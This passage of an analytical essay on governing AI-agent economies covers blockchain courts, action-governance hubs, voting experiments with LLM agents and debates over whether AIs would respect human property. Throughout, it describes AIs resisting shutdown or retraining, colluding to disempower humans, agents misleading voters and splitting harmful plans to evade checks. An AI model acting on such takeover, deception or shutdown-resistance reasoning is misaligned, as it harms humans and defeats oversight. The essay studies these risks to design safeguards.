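*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a blockchain economy with three separate powers. Agents propose and vote on a smart contract for each job, software carries out the contract, and humans judge disputes. Every agent is linked to a human owner, who loses a deposit if the agent cheats. Humans write the basic rules, which the agents can't change.

Four system agents do the clerical work. One registers agents, one runs debates, one supplies evidence, and one turns approved proposals into contracts. The design assumes that all four are trustworthy and includes no analysis of what would happen if someone corrupted them. A program compares each finished contract with the approved proposal, but it would be harder to catch the evidence agent if it slanted its evidence before a vote.

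The human judges' deposits together equal the value of the project, so bribing the necessary five out of seven would cost at least 71% of that value. Bribery would be profitable for anyone who could steal more than that, although Ruan and Zhang conclude that it would be irrational. Confiscating a judge's deposit also takes five votes, and five bribed judges would be unlikely to vote to punish themselves. The treasury would also lose money under the default settings, paying out $98,700 a month and taking in $51,000.

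As of April 2026, Ruan and Zhang had completed only small pilots with five agents. They planned 40 runs with 200 agents each, with 15% of the agents adversarial, but no completed evaluation had appeared by September 2026. Their central claim, that a population of agents will behave well if each agent's owner is accountable, is therefore still a hypothesis. It is also more about well-placed outside enforcers than about self-enforcement, because the agents rely on the clerks, the judges and the blockchain.

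*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, June 2026) makes a narrower proposal, in which an agent can plan as it likes but can't carry out certain high-risk, irreversible acts by itself. To install new software on a live system, for example, the agent must first declare the action to a central hub, which issues a random identifier and a list of the evidence required. The agent then asks three separate services to confirm that the software passed its tests, that two reviewers approved it, and that a scan found no serious security flaws. Each service signs its answer together with the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent can't forge an answer or reuse one from another request. The hub checks the signatures and, under a fixed rule, refuses the request unless every condition is met. Outsiders can recheck its decisions in a log that is hard to alter without detection.

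An agent platform could protect its bond fund in the same way, by requiring a published ruling, proof that the time for appeal has passed, and confirmation of the payee's identity before paying out any money. This would not need a blockchain, and the platform could introduce it for one kind of act at a time.

But each service confirms a different fact, so they do not back each other up. If each has a 5% chance of being corrupt, there is a 14% chance that at least one condition is unprotected. For the most dangerous acts, two unrelated services should confirm every fact. The hub also keeps the power to act, and if its operator skips the checks, the log shows this only after the money has gone. It would be safer for the bank that holds the bonds to check the signatures itself.

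Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that a fact can change between the check and the action, and that an agent could break a harmful plan into steps that are each permitted. The paper includes a working prototype but does not test it against agents that try to get around it.

### Commitments that do harm

A device that makes promises credible also makes threats credible. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if all the others turned against it. In the prisoner's dilemma above, that minimum is 1, so some very unequal outcomes qualify. Suppose player A publishes a program that it can't withdraw. The program defects 60% of the time if player B's program always cooperates with it, and always defects otherwise. B averages 1.2 if it gives in and at most 1 if it refuses, so its best reply is to give in, and A averages 3.6.

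B could have made the same demand first, so both players have a reason to commit early, before reading what the other has done. If both make the demand at once, neither program meets the other's requirement of unconditional cooperation, and both players get 1. A player that could still change its mind would have avoided this.

Commitment can also hurt people outside the deal. A monopolist is often tempted to cut its price later to attract customers who wouldn't pay the first price. Buyers expect this and wait, which forces the price down. Schlegel and Sun point out that a seller able to rule out later sales gets its monopoly power back. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) found that programs in a prisoner's dilemma could sustain more cooperation the more they could learn about each other. That cooperation is a problem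 if the programs are sellers fixing prices or agents meant to check one another's work.

A smart contract can make bribery more reliable. A corrupt judge normally has to trust the briber to pay, but a contract can hold the money and release it as soon as the judge publishes the desired ruling. A platform can refuse to host contracts that pay people for how they rule, vote or report. It can also limit forfeits to what a party has deposited, give every binding commitment an end date, and delay large payments, as The DAO's code happened to do.

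The parties to a bribe can still write their contract on a blockchain the platform doesn't control. Choosing judges at random and keeping their individual votes secret would make bribery harder, because a contract can't make a reward depend on a secret vote. But an AI judge running on secure hardware might be able to prove to a briber how it voted, so the platform should run the judges itself or forbid them to produce such proofs.

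## Letting agents make and amend the rules

A platform that puts an end date on every binding commitment needs a way to decide what comes next. Its designers can write the new rules themselves, have a program simulate the market under many draft rules and keep those that score best, or let the agents propose rules and vote on them. A design can also combine these methods, as AgentCity does with human-written basic rules and agent-made contracts.

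### Groups of people that chose their own fines

The best-known evidence for letting participants choose comes from *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992). Eight people repeatedly divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource that became less productive as they put more into it. The group earned most if it put in 36 tokens. In equilibrium each player would put in 8, or 64 in all, and the group would earn only 39% of the maximum. *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom, 2002) gives the results for groups whose members each had 25 tokens a round.

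| What the group could do | Share of the maximum earned | After subtracting fines and the cost of imposing them |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine one another | 21% | 21% |
| Fine one another, under a system the experimenters imposed | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, then use the imposed fines | 85% | 67% |
| Talk once, then vote for their own fines | 93% | 90% |

Without discussion, people fined one another so heavily that they were worse off than with no fines. Groups that voted for their own fines rarely needed them, because members broke their agreements only 4% of the time.

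The last row of the table includes only groups that wanted fines. Ostrom's earlier paper, *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, reports that six groups could choose whether to adopt fines, and four did. The other two earned 56% of the maximum, and their members broke agreements 42% of the time. All six groups together averaged about 79% of the maximum after deducting fines, compared with 67% for groups that talked and then used the imposed system. Having the choice probably helped, but by less than the table suggests.

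DeCaro, Janssen and Lee (2015), in *Synergistic effects of voting and enforcement on internalized motivation to cooperate*, avoided this problem by deciding which of their 40 groups of four students could vote and which could fine. Groups that voted on their conservation rules and could enforce them cooperated most, and kept cooperating after the researchers removed the fines. Groups with imposed rules and fines cooperated least. In groups that could vote but not fine, members who had voted against the winning rule plundered the resource.

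Other experiments produced conflicting results. *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons* found no significant difference between rules participants chose and rules experimenters imposed. In *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, discussion increased cooperation considerably, but punishment did not increase it, with or without discussion. The evidence therefore supports talking before deciding more strongly than voting on fines.

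Elinor Ostrom also studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations. In *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, Ostrom (2010) describes looking for specific rules that worked everywhere and giving up because the successful rules varied so much from place to place. The systems that lasted did share some broader principles. Most people affected by the rules could help change them, and those who benefited more contributed more. Monitors were users themselves or answered to the users. Penalties started low and rose with repeated breaches, and governments recognised the users' right to make rules. About two-thirds of more than 100 later studies supported these principles.

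It is uncertain how much of this carries over to AI agents. The scientific background to Ostrom's Nobel Prize (2009) explains that some of these institutions can be understood as equilibria of repeated games, while others are hard to explain if everyone is selfish. DeCaro and colleagues attribute part of their result to people feeling the process was fair. An agent may have no such feeling, and its owner can tell it to ignore a vote it lost.

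### Rules found by search and rules chosen by vote

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared two ways of making rules for AI agents in 180 simulations. Each simulation had six agents running on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model much weaker than the best of December 2026. In the first setting, agents on a grid gathered materials for building projects and could attack or rob one another. In the second they traded goods, and the third was a public goods game. Every ten turns, an overseer removed the agent that had contributed least, made the least progress or, in the public goods game, had the least wealth.

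Some groups had no rules. Others also started with none, but every ten turns each member could propose up to two rule changes, which the group decided by majority vote. A third set received fixed rules from a search program. Over 30 iterations, the program had a language model revise draft rules, tested the drafts in simulation and kept those that worked best.

The researchers scored each group from 0 to 1 on how productive it was, what share of its agents survived and how much conflict it had. The overseer's removals limited the score to about 0.6. After the main comparison, the researchers repeated the public goods game with different multipliers but kept the rules the search had found.

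| Setting | No rules | Rules by vote | Rules by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |
| Public goods, pot multiplied by 1.5 | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Public goods, pot multiplied by 1 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| Public goods, pot multiplied by 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

In the original public goods game, the search produced three rules. Every agent had to contribute all 10 of its tokens, spend one token on punishing anyone who contributed less, and announce that it would contribute in full. These rules worked almost perfectly. Even a group that always contributed everything would score only 0.475, because agents stop earning once the overseer removes them.

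With a multiplier of 0.75, the same rules did worse than having no rules. Each agent put in 10 tokens a round and got 7.5 back, half the 15 it had earned before. The score barely moved because it measures income against what full contribution would earn. The groups that voted could see the new multiplier and adapt. They did best, but still fell short of the 0.6 they could have scored by keeping all their tokens.

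None of the 30 groups that voted proposed that agents pay to punish one another, but 29 adopted fines or similar penalties. They wrote these as if an administrator would collect them. The simulation had no administrator, so agents read the rules and decided whether to comply. Niranjani and colleagues argue that self-governing groups are reluctant to legislate sanctions against their own members. But the agents seem to have been willing to adopt penalties as long as someone else imposed them, which looks more like second-order free-riding.

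The set-up may also have discouraged punishment. The instructions described a powerful overseer, which may have made outside enforcement seem natural. In the public goods game, an agent that spent tokens on punishing others risked becoming the poorest and being removed next. Trading agents had no action for punishing anyone. The researchers had also switched off debate, so agents voted without discussing the proposals, although discussion had helped people most.

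It is also unclear whether punishment explains why the search did better. If all five other agents followed the rule, a free-rider would gain 7.5 tokens and lose 15 to punishment, so the threat was large enough to deter free-riding. But the researchers recorded no spending on punishment under these rules. Either the threat deterred everyone, or the agents simply obeyed the instruction to contribute 10 tokens. Testing the rules without the punishment clause would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

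The search also had an advantage because it was instructed to maximise the score that the researchers used to judge the results, whereas the agents' instructions emphasised their own survival. Niranjani and colleagues suggest letting agents amend rules found by a search, but have not yet tested this. It would at least give the agents a punishment rule that they seem unlikely to propose themselves.

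### Agents that write laws as programs

If agents write a penalty as a program, the platform can carry it out. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) built a test of this called GovSim-SelfGovern. Five agents share a lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needs 7 fish a round to survive. After each round, the remaining fish double in number, up to the lake's capacity.

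After fishing, the agents discuss what to do, and each can propose a law as a short Python program. A law can cap catches, fine agents, move savings or remove a member. The software tests each law on a copy of the current game and returns any errors to the agent that proposed it, which gets two chances to fix them. The agents then vote. They see a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects, but not the code. A law that wins a majority runs in every later round until the agents amend or repeal it.

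Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, with five runs of each in every condition. The table shows how often a group lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving. A run counts as a success even if the group deliberately removed some of its members.

| Lake | Fish it can supply each round, once capacity settles (five agents need 35) | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|
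| Abundant | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Tight | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too small | 28 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The improvement under abundance was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for making six comparisons. Laws made almost no difference under scarcity, although agents often drafted ones that could have helped. On the smallest lake, four agents could survive, but five could do so only if they had savings. Agents there proposed 118 laws whose previews named members for removal, but passed only two. Of the 118, 91 were harsher than necessary because they would have removed at least two members at once.

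Rehm tried three changes on the smallest lake. Letting one agent enact laws without a vote raised the success rate to 15%, which was not a significant improvement. Letting the models reason at length raised it to 27.5%, and every group that succeeded removed members. Giving each group a shared reserve of 100 fish at the start also raised it to 27.5%, but ten of the eleven groups that succeeded kept all five members by sharing the reserve. A platform that builds up a reserve in good times may therefore never need its agents to vote on whom to expel.

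### Who controls what voters see

Some removal laws were conditional, for example on the stock falling below a certain level. If the condition was not yet met, the preview showed nobody leaving. Rehm took one such law from a run and varied only the timing of the removal. The share of votes in favour was 8% when the law removed an agent immediately and the preview named that agent, but 55% when it would remove the agent in a later round and the preview showed no removal.

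In the deferred version, two-thirds of the voters mentioned the removal when they explained their votes, so they had not simply missed what the law did. Showing them the full code instead of the summary lowered support for both versions but did not eliminate the difference between them.

Delaying the removal and leaving the victim unnamed both raised support. The deferred version got 55% support, while an immediate removal that the preview described only as "1 agent" got 15%. Adding a line that named the future victim reduced support for the deferred version to 33%. Voters were mainly protecting themselves, since naming the voter cut support by 39 percentage points and naming another agent cut it by 5.5.

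Anyone who controls the ballot can exploit a test that checks a proposed rule only against current conditions. A group of sellers could propose to expel "the least active members whenever orders fall by 20%", knowing that this would remove a rival next quarter, and the test would show no effect. Summaries of proposed rules can also mislead voters. In one run, an agent described its law as a fair lottery, although the code ranked members by how long they had been in the game, and the law passed by three votes to two.

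The surrounding text affects votes even more. In a separate test on the smallest lake, agents voted on a law that would remove them. Support was 91% with a note about their duty to the community and 2.5% with a note about self-interest. An operator that could add a sentence to every agent's instructions before a vote could therefore decide many votes without altering the ballots.

But there can be good reasons to hide names. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) draws on an argument by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock that people who disagree about particular outcomes may still agree on general rules if they don't know how those rules will affect them later. A ballot that explains how a rule chooses losers without naming the first one may lead to a fairer decision, because agents are less likely to treat the vote as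 a decision about that particular agent.

The ballot should therefore disclose every kind of harm a law can do, even if it doesn't name who would be harmed. The platform can simulate each proposal in several possible futures, including a crisis, and report how many members would lose, how much they would lose, and how the rule would choose them. Capable agents could run the code themselves and work out who is at risk, so where the choice of who loses should be impartial, the law can make it by random draw when the rule is applied.

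Someone with no stake in the result should write the summary, and owners should be able to check that every agent received the same text. Before an important vote, the platform could give two random samples of agents accurate but differently worded summaries. If one sample approves the law and the other rejects it, the wording may be deciding the result, and the platform should rewrite the ballot.

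### How hard should it be to change a rule?

The public goods experiment shows why groups need to be able to change rules. Once the multiplier fell to 0.75, a duty to contribute everything made every member poorer. But as in the buyers' boycott, agents have little reason to defend a rule that could disappear next week.

Entrenchment, or making some rules harder to change than others, is a compromise between these needs. Ghoroghi treats how hard each rule is to change as a design choice, and notes that existing frameworks for governing agents can represent levels of rules but lack a theory of which rules belong at which level.

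In Ostrom's account, a rule change is feasible only if enough members to pass it would each gain more from it than their share of the costs of negotiating the new rule, adjusting to it, and monitoring it afterwards. The voting threshold determines how many members are enough.

Suppose 100 owners vote on a change that gives 60 of them a net gain of 3 credits each and takes 10 from each of the other 40. The change passes by simple majority, even though the owners lose 220 credits overall. A two-thirds rule would stop it by requiring 67 votes. But the same rule would also stop a change that gives the 60 owners 10 credits each and takes only 1 from each of the other 40, for an overall gain of 560 credits.

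Supporters of the good change could pay seven opponents slightly more than 1 credit each to switch sides. But supporters of the bad change could also buy seven votes, for just over 70 credits, and they stand to gain 180. A better rule would require anyone who offers compensation to offer it to everyone the change harms. The bad change would then cost 400 credits, more than its supporters gain, while the good one would cost only 40. The platform would still have to estimate the losses, and owners would have a reason to exaggerate them.

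A supermajority also protects whoever benefits from a bad rule, since 34 owners can block any change. Ostrom points out that the minority has another protection, because a winning coalition's rules are easier to enforce if they benefit the other members too. The coalition has less reason to care about this when outsiders do the enforcing, so a majority that can rely on the operator's software to punish everyone else can be more selfish than one that needs the minority's help.

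Delaying rule changes protects a minority too small to block them. If the majority votes to take a larger share of everyone's bonds, 30 days' notice lets the others withdraw their money and leave, as long as the platform keeps withdrawals open. But a new kind of fraud could also continue for those 30 days before a rule against it takes effect. The platform can allow emergency rules that take effect at once and expire after two weeks unless they pass the full procedure.

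Review dates make it easier to get rid of rules that no longer work, but an automatic expiry date can weaken a rule long before the rule expires. If agents are sure that a rule will end, they face the same backward induction problem as in a market with a known closing date. Keeping the rule in force until the group replaces it is safer. The group could require a two-thirds majority to change the rule during the year but only a simple majority at an annual review. Agents would then know when change was likely and could rely on the rule between reviews.

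Some rules can adapt without a vote because they state a condition instead of a fixed amount. "Contribute only while the pot returns more than the group puts in" still works when the multiplier changes, whereas "contribute 10 tokens" does not. Similarly, a fishery could entrench the principle that the catch must not exceed regrowth and let a published formula set the tonnage each season. The best candidates for entrenchment are rules that agents use to coordinate, such as how to count votes, what the operator may never do, and which losses a majority may not impose. Prices and quotas should be easier to change.

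The amendment procedure also has to be self-enforcing. Suppose 60 of 100 owners vote for a change that needs 67 votes, then act as if it had passed. The threshold can't stop them, but it lets everyone see that the change is invalid. The other 40 can then refuse to follow the new rule, each knowing that the others have the same reason to refuse.

### When many voters are copies

All these thresholds depend on each vote representing a separate participant. If every account has a vote, an owner facing 100 united opponents can pass anything by simple majority with 101 accounts. A two-thirds rule raises that to 200 but makes blocking easier, because 51 accounts can defeat a proposal that all 100 others support. At 3 credits per new account, the owner could veto every reform for 153 credits. If only 20 of the others usually vote, 11 accounts are enough to block.

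Giving each verified owner one vote largely solves this, but many owners may still use the same model. When Rehm asked models to vote on a removal law five times under each set of conditions, without extended reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gave the same answer all five times in every set. Polling a hundred such agents in the same position would therefore add almost nothing to polling one.

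When agents tend to vote alike, the number of votes can give false confidence. If 101 independent voters each have a 60% chance of making the right choice, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If all 101 are copies that give the same answer, the majority is right only 60% of the time.

The mix of models can also decide the result. In Rehm's replay of the deferred removal law, GPT-5.4 Nano almost never voted for it, while Haiku 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 122B almost always did. If 70 of 100 owners let the same model decide how to vote, that model alone can meet a two-thirds threshold. Its developer could then change the platform's constitution through an update, perhaps without meaning to, and so could an outsider who found a phrase that swayed the model.

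Copies of the same model do not always vote together. In Rehm's game, all five agents ran on the same model in every run, but their votes still split because a law affected them differently. Owners' instructions could also cause disagreement. A platform should use past ballots and trial questions to measure how closely votes follow the choice of model, instead of assuming that users of the same model vote as a bloc.

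The platform could require separate majorities of buyers and sellers, so that a proposal that exploits either group needs that group's consent. This doesn't help if both groups use the same model. The platform could also require support from users of at least two developers' models, but that could give a veto to a developer with very few users. Under a milder rule, the platform would recount each vote without the agents that use the most common model. If the result changed, it would delay the amendment and ask those agents' owners to confirm their votes themselves.

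## Keeping humans among those the rules protect

Asking owners to confirm their votes protects only people who own an agent. A tenant whose landlord uses an agent, or a shopper who buys without one, has no vote and may have nothing the agents need. Enforcement does not guarantee that a market's rules will cover such people.

### The third buyer

Hadfield and Weingast raise the problem briefly by adding a third buyer to their model of the boycott. Suppose buyers A and B are AI agents and C is a person. Each pays 10 per period for a good worth 15, and honest delivery costs the seller 5.5. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, losing one buyer for a period costs the seller 4.05, and losing two costs 8.1. Cheating one buyer saves the seller only 5.5, so a boycott by two buyers is enough to deter it.

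Suppose the public rules count a worthless delivery as a breach only when the victim is A or B. The seller then treats both of them honestly. When it cheats C, A and B keep buying, and the seller loses less from C's refusal alone than the 5.5 it saved by cheating. The seller therefore cheats C whenever it gets the chance, which in the model is one period in five. C keeps buying because it still makes an average profit of 2 per period, though A and B make 5.

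In Hadfield and Weingast's version, A and B belong to an elite and C is a peasant. AI agents could likewise have clear, stable and well-enforced rules among themselves that did not protect any human whose cooperation the agents did not need.

C's position improves if a boycott might fail without C. Suppose the seller can reach only two of the three buyers next period, chosen at random. If only A and B boycott, the seller loses an average of one and a third sales, worth 5.4, slightly less than it saved by cheating. A and B therefore need C, who has no reason to join unless the rules protect C too.

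Even when two buyers are enough, they don't have to exclude C. If the rules cover all three buyers from the start, the seller cheats nobody, so A and B give up nothing by protecting C as long as deterrence works. As in the original model, A would risk its own protection by ignoring a wrong against another buyer. The same market can therefore sustain either a rule that includes C or one that doesn't. Whether C is protected depends largely on which rule the participants start with, and on whether A and B can later drop C while keeping everything else.

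### Why AIs might fear being next

In *The case for AI property rights* (2026), Assadi argues that AIs that own property would have a selfish reason to leave human property alone. The other 49 US states could seize Alaska's wealth, which is roughly $1 trillion excluding federal property. They could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war against them. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because everyone else would wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing. AIs that shared a property system with humans would face the same worry, even if human labour had become worthless and people lived entirely off what they owned.

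Assadi's main historical evidence is the collapse that followed the Bolsheviks' seizure of industry and crops between 1918 and 1921. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Assadi says industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures probably caused only part of the decline.

The economist Robin Hanson had already argued for relying on law in a 2009 essay, *Prefer Law To Values*. In a later post, *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson proposes that older generations use retirement and bequest contracts to pay younger ones to preserve old loyalties. If courts enforced such contracts consistently, our descendants would hesitate to break them for fear of undermining the contract law their own society relied on. Hanson accepts that this could fail in some scenarios, but considers it far easier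 than proving that AIs will always have benign values.

This fear is stronger the more robbing humans would endanger the robbers. Suppose an AI earns 2 credits per period, so its future income is worth 18 credits at δ = 0.9. If taking humans' property creates a 10% chance in each later period that other AIs will take this AI's business for good, its future income falls to about 8.5. The theft is then profitable only if the AI's share of the stolen property is worth more than about 9.5 credits. If the added risk is 1% per period, a share worth about 1.7 credits is enough.

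### Why they might not

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, implies that the added risk would be close to zero. If you saw a man take eggs from a hen in his barn, you wouldn't conclude he was a thief. Similarly, two AIs could scrupulously respect each other's property while taking ours.

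Yudkowsky and Soares also expect AIs to have ways of building trust that humans lack. AIs might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that others could verify their honesty, or jointly build a third AI to represent them both. Humans could not safely join such a project, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them. There might also not be several AIs, if one gets far enough ahead.

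A world where humans remain the legal owners of almost everything has been compared to a city whose laws give mice most of the property and control over all the big decisions. The city's human residents would predictably take over, though it would be hard to say when.

Which of these views is right depends partly on whether the things that stop majorities from robbing minorities now would also stop AIs. Plotting is dangerous because the plotters have to recruit a majority before anyone reports them. If they succeed, they create a precedent that others may use against them. Neither deterrent depends on human nature. But many people also find it repugnant to rob the helpless, and many go along with whatever arrangement exists. AIs might do neither, and it is hard to know how much of law's stability depends on these human tendencies.

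The deterrents that don't depend on human nature also weaken when the population is divided into obvious groups, such as humans and AIs. Plotters have less persuading to do if everyone already expects AIs to side with AIs. Robbing humans also sets a less alarming precedent for the AIs if no equally obvious difference divides them into groups that could be robbed next.

### Assadi's replies

Assadi thinks such lines would exist, because AIs will differ greatly in ability. In the interview, Filan objected that AIs could cut out anyone who no longer produced anything. Assadi replied that most AIs can expect newer models to make them obsolete, after which they would live off their savings like humans. They would therefore be wary of a rule that unproductive owners lose their property.

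The most capable AIs might not have this worry. Filan imagined a case in which permanently superior AIs did 60% of the work and weaker AIs did the rest. Assadi suggested that the weaker AIs might strike or demand higher wages after seeing what had happened to the humans. Filan pointed out that the superior AIs could then kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. The weaker AIs could threaten to wreck the computers first, but Assadi and Filan agreed that nobody knows how easy that would be.

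Assadi also doubts that AIs could trust one another completely. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and one party could hide a back door in a jointly built enforcer. These are good reasons to expect AIs to still have disputes. But AIs could exclude humans without perfect coordination. They would only have to agree to ignore human claims, a much simpler bargain than most.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that humans give other animals almost no legal rights. Assadi answers with an example from Katja Grace, who noted that ants could do useful work for us, such as cleaning pipes, if we could communicate with them. Humans can understand an offer, so AIs could trade with us. Greater sophistication also doesn't always lead to theft, since Amazon doesn't rob the man selling ice cream on the beach. However, the same courts and police protect both that man and Amazon, and it is unclear whether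 humans would still have the same protection as AIs.

Filan replied that animals have some grasp of not wanting to die, and people eat them anyway. Assadi answered that animals don't observe a rule against killing that people could join them in observing, and that few people have considered that AIs might follow the human example. But people who work on AI risk have considered it, and Filan's impression was that most of them are not vegetarians.

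The historical evidence is mixed. Assadi considers the nineteenth-century colonisation of Tasmania the most plausible case of colonisers benefiting from taking everything. In Assadi's view, driving the Cherokees from their land harmed the United States, because other tribes then found it harder to trust its offers. But the removal also supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, since American citizens continued to rely on their own land titles.

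Assadi concludes that humans would be safest if many kinds of AI joined the economy gradually, and in most danger if a powerful and sharply separate society of AIs appeared suddenly. In January 2026, before a year of very rapid progress, Assadi put the chance of an explosive takeoff driven by software alone at 5–10%.

### Making peace pay through trade

Assadi's argument works even if humans do nothing useful. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) instead relies on humans and AIs having something to sell each other. The paper considers AIs that can plan strategically, have goals that conflict with ours, and are strong enough that either side might win a fight. Under current law, such an AI is its developer's property. The developer has reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the AI has reason to prevent this.

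In the model, humans and AIs can each attack or ignore the other. A human attack means shutting the AIs down, retraining them or taking total control of them. An AI attack means permanently disempowering or destroying humans. The payoffs are illustrative.

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans ignore AIs | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

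This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack. Threatening the AIs with penalties doesn't help, because they already expect to lose everything. A contract not to attack doesn't help either, since a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it.

Salib and Goldstein also consider giving AIs a right not to be shut down, while letting humans keep them working mostly for human goals. This can bring peace only if the AIs get a payoff of more than 1,000 by obeying and humans keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. Both conditions can be met if the total to divide is 5,000, but not if it is 3,999. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right later.

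They propose three other rights: to make contracts, to own property and to sue for harm. An AI could then trade a vaccine design for computing time. The contract lets each side hold the other to the deal, and property rights let the AI keep what it earns. The right to sue prevents people from threatening to destroy the AI to get better terms. In the model, each side gains 3 from every honest exchange, so 1,667 exchanges bring it more than the 5,000 it could have seized.

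For evidence that trade discourages violence, Salib and Goldstein cite a 1999 review by Barbieri and Schneider, which found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. They also cite an experiment by Jha and Shayo, in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But this evidence concerns people who could not simply do without one another.

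### How much trade would be enough

The figure of 1,667 makes peace look easier than it is. In the model, an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total no matter when it attacks, as though it gave back everything it had earned from trade. A real attacker could trade for years, keep the proceeds and then attack, so only future trade gives it a reason not to.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and suggest that including it would only require more exchanges. But at δ = 0.9 per exchange, an endless series of gains of 3 is worth only 30 today. The series is worth more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If the two sides trade daily, that is a yearly discount factor of about 0.80, which is not very demanding. If they trade once a year, they need either extraordinary patience or much larger deals. The trade must also have no known end, or both sides will plan to attack before it ends.

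Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack remains an equilibrium even if trade is valuable enough. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, an AI does better by trading only when it thinks there is at least an even chance that humans will trade too. If trade is worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting the rights early, while humans could still force AIs to work for nothing. AIs would then have more reason to believe that humans want peace, because humans would be giving up an advantage.

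Humans also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they can have it even if AIs become better at every task. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour gains by paying an accountant $300 for a tax return she could do herself in half an hour, because she can bill $500 in that time. Likewise, an AI that is short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it can use its chips for something more valuable. But an AI that is short of energy has a reason to take the energy that people need to live.

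An AI could also spend its earnings on becoming strong enough to win a war. Salib and Goldstein reply that without these rights, an AI able to threaten humans would have attacked anyway, so at worst the rights delay the conflict. But the delay might remove whatever chance humans had of winning. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest forbidding AIs to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons or political influence. Fines could enforce these duties, because AIs would now have money to lose. But an AI about to win a war has little reason to fear a fine, so the duties could fail when humans most need them.

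It is also unclear who would pay to build an AI that could keep its wages. In the AXRP interview, Assadi suggested that developers could train AIs to hand over their wages willingly, or that the law could give developers a share. Filan objected that a developer able to train AIs to be this generous could probably train them to be safe in other ways too, which would make property rights less important. Assadi replied that the values of later AIs might drift from those of the first.

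Trade and the fear of being next protect humans under different conditions. If all AIs act as one, none of them fears being next, and only trade protects humans. If human labour becomes worthless, humans must rely mostly on that fear for protection. Neither offers much protection against united AIs that have no use for humans, which is the situation Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

### Designing for human protection

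Most agents today act for human owners, who can defend their own interests. Assadi doesn't think it makes sense to give current AIs property, because they lack goals that persist from one setting to another. But the way a platform now treats humans who have no agents may be hard to change once agents depend less on people.

A designer can start by listing what people provide that agents need, such as customers' money, repairs, electricity and legal signatures, and then estimate what it would cost the agents to do without each one. If the agents could replace the people who repair their servers for 50 credits, a threat to stop repairs can't protect human claims worth much more than that. The people also have to withdraw their work together, or the agents can pay a few of them to carry on.

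A platform can make people more necessary by giving them a part in enforcement. For example, an association of human customers could hold one of the keys to the bond fund. But an artificial role protects people only as long as agents can't easily move to a platform without it. The mice in Yudkowsky and Soares's city had plenty of formal power, but it didn't protect them.

The designer should also make it hard for agents to separate human claims from AI claims. Hanson recommends making the distinction between "them" and "us" less conspicuous, and using similar institutions to keep the peace among AIs and between AIs and people. A platform could use the same registry, contracts and appeals for people and agents. It could hold people's savings in funds that also contain agents' money, so that freezing a fund would hurt both. A zero-knowledge proof could confirm that a claim was valid without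 revealing whether its holder was a person or an agent.

Agents could still guess who was human from how slowly a customer replied. People also need some special treatment, such as notices in plain language and time to cancel a purchase, which makes them easier to identify. Salib and Goldstein's proposed duties would distinguish humans from AIs even more clearly, because they apply only to AIs. A limit on how much computing power any account can control without an inspection would serve part of the same purpose and apply to people, companies and AIs.

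Finally, agents should be unable to ignore harm to humans without weakening the rules that protect the agents themselves. In the example of the three buyers, C stays safe if A can't abandon C without losing its own protection. A platform can create this link by recording frauds against people and agents in one registry, with the same definitions and penalties. Anyone who traded with a barred seller would then face the same penalty, whether the seller had cheated a person or an agent.

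Agents might respond by copying the registry and deleting the human cases, much as the users who left Steem for Hive copied the ledger and left out the company's tokens. Suppose honouring human claims costs an agent 0.5 credits per period, so that the future costs are worth 4.5 credits today at δ = 0.9. If moving to the edited registry costs 3 credits, the agent gains by moving once enough others do. If it costs 10, the agent stays. Protections for humans are more likely to last if honouring them costs agents little.

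This conflicts with the earlier advice to make records portable. Signing the whole registry would partly solve the problem by letting anyone detect a copy with missing cases. It would expose a single dishonest platform, but it wouldn't stop a large group of agents that had openly agreed to leave humans out.

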